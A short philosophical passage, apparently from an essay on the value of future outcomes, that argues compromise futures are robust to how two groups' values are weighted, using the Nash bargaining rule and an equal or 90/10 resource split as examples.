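Compromise futures withstand this objection better than common-sense utopia does, partly because a compromise can be near-best for both groups. The earlier deal over the Milky Way is an example, so the combined fraction must be near 1 under any weighting. The Nash rule for choosing a compromise also needs no common unit. It picks the compromise with the largest product of the two sides' gains, and doubling one side's values doubles every product, so the choice stays the same.

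An equal split between two linear views that want different things keeps less value, but the estimate is just as robust. The split is worth about half on each view, so it is worth about half however we match the two scales. If one group gets 90% of the resources and the other 10%, the combined fraction could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, so it is more honest to report the two numbers separately than to choose a rule for combining them.
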